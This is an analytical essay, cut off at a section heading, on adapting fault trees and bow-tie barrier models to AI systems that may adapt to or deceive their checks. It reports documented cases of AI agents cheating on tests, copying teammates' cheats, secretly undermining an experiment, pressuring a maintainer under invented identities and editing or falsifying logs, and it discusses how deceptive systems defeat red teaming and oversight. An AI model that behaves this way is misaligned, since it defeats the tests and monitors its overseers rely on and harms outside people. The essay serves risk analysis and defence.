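# Fault Trees and Bow-Tie Diagrams When the Hazard Is an Adaptive or Deceptive AI System

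## What a barrier model assumes about a hazard

Safety engineers draw fault trees and bow-tie diagrams to work out how an accident could happen and what could prevent it. Both methods assume that harm has a source, such as a tank of chlorine or a worn brake, and that an organisation puts measures between that source and the people it could hurt. Engineers developed the methods for missiles, nuclear plants and chemical works, and researchers now use them for AI systems too. It is less certain that the methods fit AI systems, because an AI system, unlike a worn brake, may have read the inspection schedule.

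*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines a hazard as the source of risk. It can be a chemical, a machine, a person or an AI system. A barrier is any measure meant to stop a chain of events leading to harm, or to limit the harm. A hazard is passive if its behaviour does not depend on the barriers, and adaptive if it changes its behaviour in response to them, whether or not it intends harm. The extreme case is scheming, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. Most barrier analyses are static, meaning that the analyst fixes the routes to harm and their probabilities in advance, and neither changes when the hazard's behaviour does.

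### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

To build a fault tree, an analyst names one unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller "basic events" that would cause it. Gates join the events. An OR gate passes a fault upwards if at least one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) gives the example of a plant with two diesel generators and a battery. The plant loses all its on-site DC power only if both generators and the battery fail, so an AND gate joins the three failures.

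The most useful thing to get out of a fault tree is its list of minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. In the handbook's example, a reactor draws its water through two pumps, side by side, and then through a single valve. The top event T is "no water reaches the reactor". Write A and B for the failure of each pump, C for the valve failing closed, a dot for "and" and a plus sign for "or". Then

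T = C + A·B

and the minimal cut sets are {C} and {A, B}. A stuck valve together with a broken pump would also stop the water, but that combination is not minimal, because the valve alone is enough. Real trees start out much messier, and Boolean algebra boils them down. The handbook gets to this result from (A + B + C)·(C + A·B). In a large system the payoff is a list of the places where one failure, or two, will do.

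Rausand (2005) dates the first fault tree analysis to 1962, when Bell Telephone Laboratories applied it to the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Boeing then improved the technique. The first large application came in October 1975, when the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) credits that study with showing that analysts could break a catastrophic failure into observable pieces, give each piece a probability and combine the probabilities into an estimate for the whole.

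That study also relied on a second diagram, the event tree, which traces events forward in time. NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), the appendix that explains the method, starts from a burst cooling pipe. Five things should then happen: the reactor shuts down, emergency water cools the core, other systems remove radioactivity and then heat from the containment building, and the building holds. Each of these either works or fails, so the tree has 2⁵ = 32 paths. Many of these paths make no sense and can be removed. For example, if the emergency water never arrives, the core melts whether or not the pumps could have kept recirculating it. Removing such paths reduces one version of the tree from 32 paths to 12. Fault trees then provide the probability that each safety function fails.

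Officials had hoped to use the study to persuade the public that meltdowns were very unlikely, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the agency's historian, Tom Wellock. Outside reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to a summary that played down how uncertain the numbers were. The NRC disowned the summary. The Three Mile Island accident followed two months later, in 1979. Regulators returned to the method after the accident, which had involved a small loss of coolant and mistakes by operators. The study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

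The bow-tie diagram, which came after fault trees and event trees, puts causes on the left, one central event in the middle, and consequences on the right. Prevention barriers sit on the lines between the causes and the event, and mitigation barriers on the lines between the event and the consequences. According to *Bowtie Analysis and Barrier-Based Risk Management*, from the pharmaceutical engineering association ISPE, the first such diagrams appeared in a 1979 lecture at the University of Queensland, and Shell made the method its company standard in the early 1990s. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, describes the bow-tie in *The origins and evolution of the BowTie methodology* as a simplified fusion of fault and event trees and considers it strongest as a qualitative tool.

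A bow-tie simplifies a fault tree mostly by hiding its gates. In *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety and the Energy Institute, a barrier on a line stands for an AND gate with two inputs, "demand on barrier" and "barrier fails". Several causes leading to one central event form an OR gate. A bow-tie therefore has a fault tree's logic even without numbers, and the handbook keeps the fault tree's requirement that barriers be independent.

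### A coding agent behind three barriers

In an invented example, a company uses an AI coding agent to write changes to its live software. Each year the agent makes 200 errors that would do damage if they went live. A change normally passes through automated tests, then human review, then a release check. Each of these barriers has a miss rate, the average probability that it fails to stop an error that reaches it. For urgent fixes, engineers can use an emergency route that skips the release check. One change in 1,000 takes this route.

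| Route | Share of changes | Tests miss | Review misses | Release check misses | Share of errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Emergency | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.05 | skipped | 0.005 |

The average over both routes is

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.005 ≈ 0.000105

and 200 errors a year times 0.000105 gives 0.021 harmful events a year, or roughly one in 48 years. That is a long-run average. It amounts to about a 2% chance of an event in any given year, and about 19% over ten years. The emergency route handles 0.1% of the changes and accounts for nearly 5% of the expected events, which is worth knowing but would not alarm most managers.

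The fault tree for this system has "harmful error goes live" at the top. Given an error, the tests must miss it and the reviewer must miss it, and then either the release check misses it too or the change takes the route that has no release check. That makes two minimal cut sets:

- tests miss, review misses, release check misses (probability 0.0001)
- tests miss, review misses, change takes the emergency route (probability 0.000005)

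They add up to the same 0.000105, which is a very slight overcount because both sets can hold at once. In this form, "change takes the emergency route" is a basic event with a probability of 0.001, drawn with the same symbol as a valve that sticks once in a thousand demands.

### Five assumptions behind one event in 48 years

The figure is correct if the following hold:

1. The hazard source does not choose its route.
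2. The miss rates do not depend on the hazard source.
3. Barriers fail independently, unless the analyst has modelled a link between them.
4. Past tests predict future performance.
5. The analyst has listed the important routes.

Each of them has a definite place in the calculation.

The weights 0.999 and 0.001 contain an assumption about choice of route. The company knows that one change in 1,000 takes the emergency route, and the calculation uses the same figure for the share of harmful errors that take it. This is reasonable if errors fall on changes at random. If q is the share of harmful errors on the emergency route, the number of events a year is 200 × (0.0001 + 0.0049q). If the company has a bad year and q rises to 0.01, the result is 0.03 events a year, or one in 34 years. For a passive hazard, q depends on how often the company has emergencies. If the hazard is an agent that can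 itself mark a change as urgent, q also depends on the agent.

The 1975 study acknowledges this. Its event trees were a modified form of the decision trees that business analysts used, and the NRC appendix says the name was changed because reactor safety systems are largely automated, so an accident "involves few decisions". Vesely and colleagues briefly touch on the same boundary when they suggest that an analyst studying the loss of a submerged submarine might separate failure under hostile attack from failure in routine operation.

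The model also treats the miss rates, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, as constants, which is questionable even when the hazard isn't adaptive. The table uses the same review miss rate on both routes, though a reviewer probably misses more at three in the morning with the site down. If review misses 0.2 of errors in an emergency, the estimate changes from one event in 48 years to one in 42. A bigger problem is that a miss rate is an average over a mix of errors. Suppose nine errors in ten crash the program and the tests catch all of them, while one in ten is silent and the tests catch none. The average miss rate is 0.1. If a new version of the agent makes three silent errors in ten, the same tests miss 0.3 of errors, and the estimate changes from one event in 48 years to one in 16. The mix depends on the hazard source, and if the source is passive, the mix doesn't depend on what the tests can detect.

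Multiplying miss rates measured separately for each barrier assumes that the barriers fail independently. The tests remove nine-tenths of the harmful errors before a change reaches the reviewer, so the calculation should use the reviewer's miss rate on the remaining tenth. If the company measured the 0.05 on a sample of all errors, it may be the wrong rate for those that remain. Vesely and colleagues tell analysts to define the second input of an AND gate as "input B given the occurrence of A" wherever the first failure changes the situation. According to the NRC appendix, the form of an event tree likewise does not imply independence, provided that someone defines the dependencies. In the study's pressurised-water reactor, two injection systems and a spray system all drew on a single water tank, so the analysts put that tank into all three fault trees. The notation can represent shared weaknesses,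 which engineers call common-cause failures when they disable several barriers at once, but only if someone knows about them and includes them.

The fourth assumption is that the test used to estimate a barrier's failure rate predicts how the barrier will perform in use. Suppose engineers planted 50 errors for the release check to catch and it missed one. The estimated failure rate is 0.02, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be 0.1, in which case the company should expect an event about every ten years. More trials would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't show whether next year's errors will resemble the planted ones. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses phishing as an example. Attackers learn from failed attempts, so a model that treats each attack as a fresh draw from the same distribution underestimates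 the chance of an eventual breach. An AI system that can tell a test from real work creates a related problem, because the trial itself may be unrepresentative.

The assumption of completeness is easy to overlook because it is implicit in the number of terms: the sum has two because someone listed two routes. If there were a third, unlisted route, such as an old service account that can write straight to the live system, and one harmful error in 10,000 went through it without meeting a barrier, that would add 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02 events a year and almost double the total. No improvement to the tests, the review or the release check would reduce that addition. Vesely and colleagues warn that a fault tree covers only "the most credible faults as assessed by the analyst". The NRC historian similarly remarks that the 1975 study's odds could be realistic only with sufficient data and engineers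 imaginative enough to think of the important sequences. This is a greater concern for AI. Jackson and colleagues argue that classical risk assessment presumes failure modes that analysts can specify in advance, which suits a system of well-understood components but poorly suits a language model in an open-ended environment.

All of these assumptions can be wrong for a pump, but the pump does nothing to make them wrong. If an analyst overestimates one valve's probability of failure and underestimates another's, the errors may partly cancel, because the water's path doesn't depend on where the analyst erred. An adaptive hazard may target the barrier whose probability of failure was underestimated, and then the errors no longer cancel.

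### Bow-ties for AI systems

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, nonetheless recommended bow-ties to companies that aim to build human-level AI. The central event in their sketch is a model copying itself during training or just after. The causes include access to spare hardware and the model's ability to persuade a person to give it access. The preventive barriers include an air gap and a rule that several people must authorise a step. The difficulty is already visible in this example, because a model that can persuade people can use that ability on the people whose authorisation serves as a barrier.

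Koessler and Schuett themselves warn that a bow-tie assumes a linear causal chain and ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls. CCPS and EI reject the charge of linearity, arguing that the layout does not commit its users to any theory of how accidents happen. That defence works when a person reads the diagram and keeps the complications in mind, but it helps less when someone multiplies probabilities along the diagram's lines.

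Product developers can fill in these diagrams without much trouble. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different team building AI agents for users. Each developer completed a bow-tie for one risk their team had tried to reduce, with causes and preventive controls on one side and consequences and protective controls on the other. The interviewers set this as an exercise, so it shows what developers would put in a bow-tie, but not whether their teams draw them unprompted. Fifteen of the 35 described restricting the agent to predetermined actions or outputs. Fourteen checked its actions, sometimes with a second AI model as the judge, and nine limited the data and tools it could reach. Seven required a person to approve or revise what it did.

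The developers had no reliable way to tell whether the controls worked. In terms of the coding-agent example, they had the column headings but no miss rates. One developer's remark about rules that an agent can break also describes the problem of adaptive hazards well: "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints."

Others do supply numbers. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation study based on an incident that year involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, multiplies five probabilities: that an agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, that it escapes containment, that it gains usable access, that it keeps that access, and that nobody detects it. The paper presents this as a simplified model with fixed probabilities, and attributes the risk to the agent's own optimisation pressure rather than to random part failure. Both statements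 are accurate, but they are in tension because fixed probabilities are used for parts that fail at random.

Touzet and colleagues give the bow-tie that best shows the difficulty, in a table of risk analysis techniques. Its central event is that humans lose effective control over a powerful AI agent. The causes are emergent capabilities, rapid self-improvement and "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves as its developers want while it pursues something else, which is close to scheming. The preventive barriers are red teaming (testers attack or provoke the system to bring out bad behaviour), limits on computing power, and interpretability tools, which examine what goes on inside a model. The right side of the bow-tie has the consequences, up to global catastrophe, and the mitigating barriers, which are international shutdown protocols, human oversight and an incident plan.

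Red teaming is a sensible barrier against an emergent capability. The testers probe for abilities that the developers did not expect, and if they probe widely enough they have a fair chance of finding them. Deceptive alignment is harder to catch, because a deceptively aligned system behaves well in front of people who are checking. The more completely a system does this, the less the red team will see. A test that catches most clumsy misbehaviour may catch almost no deception, and its clean report will look just like the report on a safe system. Deceptive alignment therefore both creates the demand on the barrier and raises the barrier's miss rate.

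A bow-tie diagram draws a line from a cause, through a barrier, to the central event. This line shows the demand the cause places on the barrier, but no line shows the cause's effect on the barrier's miss rate. The closest standard notation is what CCPS and EI call a degradation factor, a note attached to a barrier that names something that could impair it. An analyst can and should attach "system recognises the exercise" to the red-teaming barrier, so that the concern is recorded. But the note then looks like a separate problem, similar to missed maintenance, when the impairment comes from the cause already shown on the left of the diagram.

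Deception also weakens some barriers more than others. A cap on computing power does not rely on the system showing its true behaviour, so deception alone does not weaken it. Interpretability tools examine the system's internals and may keep some of their value. Human oversight, on the right-hand side of the diagram, depends heavily on what the system reports, so deceptive alignment can also weaken a barrier that comes after the central event.

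Another row of the same table covers a method that scores each failure for severity, occurrence and detection. There, Touzet and colleagues rate the detection of deceptive alignment as "Extremely Low", since the deception is by definition not obvious. A reviewer who wants the bow-tie to agree with that score has to draw red teaming separately on the deceptive-alignment line and give it a much worse rating there than against emergent capabilities.

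## Deciding whether a hazard can adapt

An analyst who rates red teaming lower against deception than against unexpected capabilities has already judged that only deception responds to the testers. It is better to judge openly whether each hazard on the diagram responds to them before doing any arithmetic, because that determines which miss rates the analyst may treat as constants.

Asking whether a hazard is intelligent, or whether it wants to do harm, doesn't get the analyst very far. People disagree about the answers, and no number in the calculation depends on them directly. Four narrower questions are more useful:

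1. Can the hazard observe the barrier?
2. Can it choose among routes?
3. Can it alter the barrier?
4. Can it influence the evidence about the barrier?

A hazard can observe a barrier directly or through its results. For example, a coding agent can observe automated tests by opening the test file or by learning whether each submission passed. Training can have the same effect. If developers train a model against a filter's verdicts, the finished model may avoid whatever the filter detects, even if it never had access to the filter's code. Observation alone doesn't invalidate the calculation, because a hazard that can observe a barrier but can't act on what it observes is still passive.

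A hazard can choose among routes if several routes lead to the same harm and its behaviour helps determine which one it takes, as when the coding agent can mark its own changes as urgent. The analyst's list of routes may then also be incomplete, because an agent that searches for routes may find one the analyst missed.

An agent can alter a barrier if it has write access to the test suite or can persuade a reviewer. The barrier's miss rate then depends on the hazard. If one administrator account controls two barriers, an agent that obtains the account can weaken both, so the barriers' failures are no longer independent either.

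The evidence about a barrier includes logs, the agent's own reports, and the agent's behaviour in the trials used to measure the barrier's miss rate. If a hazard can influence this evidence, the measured miss rate may not apply outside the trials.

Each answer applies to one hazard and one barrier, and many answers depend on permissions. For example, an analyst can check the file settings to see whether an agent can write to the test directory, without taking a position on machine intentions.

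### Four hazards compared

| Hazard | Observes barrier | Chooses route | Alters barrier | Influences evidence | Assumptions that adaptation breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing component | No | No | Only by accident | No | None |
| Model that exploits a scoring rule | Yes | Yes | If it has write access | Yes, as a side effect | Fixed route, fixed miss rates, predictive tests; often independence and a complete list |
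| Hostile user | Partly, by probing | Yes | Rarely, unless an insider | Partly | Fixed route, fixed miss rates, predictive tests, complete list; often independence |
| Scheming AI | Yes, if capable enough | Yes | By access or persuasion | Yes, deliberately | Potentially all five |

A leaking pipe can flood the alarm that should have detected the leak. The analyst has to model the link between these two failures, but the leak is not adapting to the alarm, since the water would have flooded anything else in the same spot.

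A model that exploits a scoring rule has no plan to deceive anyone. It produces whatever earns the score, and if the scoring has a flaw, some of what earns the score will be wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it takes very little sophistication. Suppose the coding agent faces a task it can't do correctly, and each time the tests reject a wrong answer it submits a different one. If the tests miss each wrong answer with probability 0.1, independently, the chance that one gets through within ten attempts is

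1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The tests are unchanged and still miss one wrong answer in ten, but they now let through an error on about two such tasks in three. If the year's 200 harmful errors all came from tasks like this, the estimate would change from one event in 48 years to one in about seven. The evidence is also misleading, because the agent's high pass rate looks like good work.

Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic in much the same way, without having any intentions. Adaptation requires only a process that produces variety and keeps what gets past the barrier. Retrying and training are both such processes.

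A hostile user acts with intent, learning from each refusal, rewording the request, and moving to whichever product or language has the weakest filter. A disguise that fools one filter may well fool the next, which undermines the assumption that filters fail independently. An outsider usually can't edit the filters or do much to affect the company's earlier trials, but those trials didn't include the outsider's latest idea, and an attack that passes for ordinary traffic leaves ordinary-looking logs. An analyst who classifies only the model will also miss that a hostile user can make an otherwise passive model part of an adaptive hazard by supplying a strategy for it to carry out.

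A scheming AI could break every assumption, depending on its abilities and access. It differs from the reward-hacking model mainly in how it affects the evidence. A company can often expose reward hacking by adding tests the model hasn't seen. A scheming system would try to behave well on those too, if it recognised them as tests.

### Harm from a system that works well

Analysts usually fill in a fault tree by asking how each part could fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why this is too narrow. It separates incompetence-based hazards, in which a system seems to try to do what people want and fails, from competence-based hazards, in which it succeeds at something people don't want. A coding agent that misreads an instruction and wipes a customer database is an incompetence-based hazard. If someone asks the agent to make the test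 suite run faster and it does so by deleting the slow tests, the hazard is competence-based.

Familiar measures such as accuracy and robustness detect incompetence fairly well. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that competence-based hazards are harder to find, because the assessor has to identify the harmful outcomes among many successful ways of reaching a goal.

The coding agent's three barriers show how an analyst can miss such a hazard. Suppose the agent writes a harmful change that passes all three. The tests run and give correct results for the cases they contain, the reviewer is alert and reads tidy code, and the release check covers every item on its list. An analyst who asks how each barrier could fail will list timeouts, tired reviewers and outages, but may never list "change passes every check and does harm". A fault tree can include that event, since a basic event doesn't have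 to be a breakage, but asking only how each barrier could fail can lead the analyst to overlook it.

Wisakanto and colleagues propose that the analyst take one capability at a time, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible if the system has as much of that capability as it plausibly could. They also look for dangerous combinations of capabilities. For example, an agent that plans well but understands side effects poorly can carry out an unsafe plan skillfully. They expect competence-based hazards to cause the greater harm, which is plausible, but they offer arguments for this and no measurements.

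Competence and adaptation are separate properties. A chatbot that gives anyone who asks accurate instructions for something dangerous is a competence-based hazard. It is passive if it answers the same way whatever filters surround it, and a static barrier model can handle it once somebody has listed the hazard. According to Wisakanto and colleagues, the static model has problems when the system itself can discover and exploit previously unknown failure modes. Component failure rates can then no longer be combined into a failure rate for the whole system.

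### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments now provide good evidence that AI systems can adapt to a barrier without any plan to deceive. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. Each agent received a programming problem with a visible test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could pass the faulty test only by tampering with it or writing code for its input, which Vaid counts as cheating. A program flagged suspected cheating, and language models that weren't given the experimental condition checked the flagged cases.

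Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of their submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. One sentence in the team instructions caused the increase. It explained how the barrier worked: code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

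Teammates had the larger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An analyst who multiplied the solo rate by itself would put the chance that two agents both cheat at about 0.5%. If the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheat and copies it 94% of the time, the chance is nearly 7%.

Catching cheats did not prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, a miss rate of 0.6%, which is better than any barrier in the coding-agent example. The cheats stayed in the shared record, almost all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. A static barrier model would include the reviewer's low miss rate but treat the number of attempts as fixed. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that any visible cheat,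 accepted or not, also shows agents a method that works.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each and no labels on anyone's work. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for agents without one. Three rounds after the spread began, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when the honest agents posted warnings.

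The effect didn't carry over when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, where none of 3,055 cheated. Models also differed. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% in one OpenAI model and from 9% to 86% in another, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That ranking may not be stable, since Vaid cites another group that found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The study shows how strongly agents can respond to a flawed check, but it can't be used to estimate the cheating rate of another company's agents.

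### Scheming outside staged tests

Scheming requires concealment as well as adaptation, and the evidence for it is thinner. Much of the best-known evidence comes from scenarios that researchers built to provoke it. In one such case study from 2026, Anthropic found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined an experiment it objected to and admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered but disclosed it. Such studies show what a model can do, but an analyst also needs to know how it behaves outside scenarios designed to provoke scheming.

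METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* where an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The catalogue leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. Of the 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own capability tests and most of the others from developers' published reports. METR found both overreach and deception in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if anyone had applied it. The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests and depended on companies to disclose others.

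METR compiled the list for a review of February and March 2026, and its finding about logs is less reassuring now. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents under evaluation joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. It also reports that some agents falsified small parts of their own transcripts.

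On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, in 10 of which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting harmful code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. In terms of the four questions, the agent tried to alter a human barrier and to influence the evidence, and nobody had instructed it to deceive.

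This is still not scheming in the strict sense, because the agent was working on its assigned task and the people it tried to deceive were outsiders. AISI also notes that it had opened internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and that a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI can't tell to what extent the agent believed the situation was real.

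The largest collection of incidents from ordinary use comes from social media. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) gathered 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI alongside scheming or a shocked reaction and included an image or a shared chat. A language model scored the promising ones from 0 to 9. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 698 distinct incidents scored 5 or more. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts on the subject rose only 1.7-fold.

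Some of these incidents fit the four questions closely. One agent, blocked from deleting files, found another way to delete them, and another edited a settings file to widen its own permissions. But 516 of the 698 scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. A score of 5 can mean that the system misbehaved without concealing it, or that the evidence was only partial. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some reports may be fake despite their screening, and that part of the rise could reflect better reporting or heavier use of agents.

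Hopman, Elstner and colleagues found a much lower figure in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, a controlled study that put agents in four realistic settings with an opportunity to scheme but no push towards it. According to Elstner's summary, the baseline rate was close to zero, except for a Gemini model that reached 3% in one setting. Prompts written to encourage goal-directedness could produce high rates, but prompt text from real products rarely did. The behaviour was also brittle, since removing a single tool could cut the rate from 59% to 7%. Closer oversight sometimes raised the rate. The settings were still staged, so a model that recognised them as tests could have behaved better than usual.

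OpenAI reached a similar view in 2025 after tests with the evaluation firm Apollo Research. Its *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports no evidence that deployed models could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming, but predicts that the potential for harmful scheming will grow as models take on longer and more consequential tasks.

### The sceptics' case

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on scheming by comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. The critics work at AISI, which published its incident report a year later, so their criticism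 doesn't come from a lack of interest in AI risk.

Critics complain first about anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA. Most retellings leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also find that some studies lack controls. A well-known paper on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, instructed or trained its models to underperform, so its results can't rule out that the models were simply doing as they were told. They argue, too, that the cover story produces much of the behavior. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert, and told that another is better, may waver between them, and they think many scheming experiments have the same structure with a more threatening story. They also object to words such as "pretending" and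 "willing", which suggest a stable character with beliefs and desires that nobody has shown the model to have.

These criticisms are fair, and they still apply to some of the newer evidence. The posts from X are a large collection of anecdotes with no comparison group. The total number of AISI's runs is known (10), but one agent was responsible for most of the activity. Vaid's experiments hold up much better because they have controls, counts and predictions fixed in advance, but they concern open rule-breaking and provide little evidence about concealment. Hopman and colleagues varied one condition at a time, as the critics recommend, and found very little scheming.

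The complaint about language matters less to a barrier analyst than to a psychologist. The four questions are about whether a system's behaviour depends on the barrier. If a model underperforms on a test because it was prompted to, the test result is still wrong, and a hostile user can write such a prompt.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that a fully compliant model is less dangerous because people can tell it what to do. This is reassuring only to the extent that the model complies, and every agent in Vaid's experiments had been instructed not to cheat.

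They also reject the argument that the stakes are high enough for researchers to accept any sign of scheming as evidence. Letting the stakes affect how researchers read the evidence, they argue, leads to groupthink. They are right, but an analyst can think scheming unlikely and still take precautions against it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

### Classifying a hazard when the evidence is mixed

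A cautious analyst can give the four questions different defaults. If an AI agent can observe a barrier and has more than one way to act, the analyst should assume it will adapt to the barrier's rules, since the evidence for reward hacking is strong. Labeling the hazard "passive" then requires support, such as permissions that leave the agent no choice of route and no chance to retry.

Systems have deliberately interfered with the evidence, but nobody knows how often. It is sensible to treat interference as possible, and to look for a second source of evidence wherever a barrier's miss rate depends on the system's own good behaviour in trials. The evidence is weakest for long-term scheming towards hidden goals, which fits better in worst-case planning than in frequency estimates.

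A company should ask the four questions again whenever it adds a tool, rewrites the instructions or lets agents read each other's work, because such changes can make the earlier classification out of date. One tool raised Hopman and colleagues' rate from 7% to 59%, and one sentence changed the behaviour of Vaid's agents.

If the analyst classifies a passive hazard as adaptive, the company pays for precautions it doesn't need, accepts delays, and may discard good failure data. The opposite mistake makes the calculated risk too low, and the company may spend its money on a barrier that the hazard can get around.

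The coding agent gives a rough idea of the sums. Suppose the company considers barring the agent's changes from the emergency route. If the agent is passive, this prevents about 0.001 harmful events a year, or one in a thousand years. If the agent adapts so that a tenth of its harmful errors take that route, it prevents 0.098 a year, or about one a decade. Suppose also that slower urgent fixes cost the company, each year, 1% of what a harmful event would cost. With p as the probability that the agent adapts in this way, closing the route pays when

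0.001 × (1 − p) + 0.098 × p > 0.01

which is true if p is above about 0.09. A manager who is 90% sure that the agent is passive should still close the route, though only just. If the delays cost 10% of a harmful event each year, closing it wouldn't pay even if the agent were certain to adapt in this way, and the company would do better to design a release check quick enough for emergencies.

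## Using a fault tree without failure rates

The emergency route calculation works only if the company can estimate p, the probability that the agent adapts. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) had the same problem with saboteurs. It couldn't cover sabotage fully because the study team found no convincing way to estimate the probability of an attack on any target. The team said it believed nuclear plants would be hard to sabotage on a scale that harmed many people, but it gave no figure.

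An analyst without failure rates can still use the logic of a fault tree. The reactor with two pumps and a single valve loses its water through the same combinations of failures whether the pumps wear out or somebody sabotages them. In the 1970s, engineers at Sandia Laboratories used this fact to work out which parts of a nuclear plant need guarding. *Fault Tree Analysis for Vital Area Identification* (Varnado and Ortiz, 1979) describes how to find a set of places whose protection would block every listed route to sabotage, without estimating how likely an attack is or which route a saboteur would prefer.

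If the protection holds, it doesn't matter that the hazard can choose its route or learn from failed attempts. But this approach depends almost entirely on the list being complete.

### From random faults to rooms

US rules require nuclear plants to protect "vital areas", which contain the equipment whose loss could expose the public to radiation. *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees* (Varnado and Whitehead, 2008) reports that the NRC's first guideline treated essentially all safety equipment as vital. That policy is expensive because a plant has backups for most safety functions, and a saboteur would often have to defeat several of them.

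The sabotage tree has a release of radioactive material above a federal limit as its top event. Below it are the places the material could come from, such as the reactor core and the stored fuel. A saboteur could melt the core of a running reactor in three ways:

- cause a leak of cooling water too large for the emergency systems to replace
- cause a smaller leak and disable the emergency systems
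- upset the reactor in some other way and disable the systems that would bring it under control

The analyst develops each of these further until the branches end in single acts, such as disabling a pump or cutting a pipe.

Much of this can come from the plant's existing safety analysis, but Varnado and Whitehead tell analysts to discard its probabilities and edit its events. Safety analysts often leave out events that almost never happen by chance, such as a sound, heavy pipe bursting. These have to go back in, because an attacker with explosives can burst a pipe. The analyst removes random breakdowns and maintenance outages, since the analysis need not assume that a pump is already broken when the attack comes. The analyst still assumes that the plant has lost its outside power, because an attacker can cut it without entering the site.

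An analyst can count on the plant's operators to prevent the damage only if they have enough time, safe access, working equipment, an approved procedure and training, and the attackers can't interfere. The analyst also can't dismiss a cable by assuming that an intruder wouldn't know which one to cut.

Next, the analyst replaces each act with every place from which someone could do it. In Varnado and Whitehead's example, a saboteur could disable the control power to a diesel generator from the battery room, the switchgear room, the reactor control room or the cable spreading room. The event "disable control power" becomes an OR gate with four rooms under it. Remote locations are easy to forget, such as those of a valve's switch and power supply.

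This step makes the tree much simpler. A typical tree has millions of combinations of acts, but Varnado and Ortiz report that the version with locations usually has no more than about a hundred terms. If one room contains a pump, its valves and its cables, thousands of ways of wrecking them reduce to "the saboteur gets into this room". Each plant they studied had 20 to 40 vital areas. A saboteur could cause a release by getting into any one of three to seven areas, or into any of another 50 to 90 combinations of two or more areas.

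Some combinations of acts cause a release only if they are done in a certain order. The trees don't show order, so Varnado and Ortiz assume that the saboteur always picks an order that causes the release. This assumption may lead a plant to guard more than it needs to, but it won't cause the analyst to miss a route. It is also sensible for an AI agent that can plan.

### Finding the smallest sets to protect

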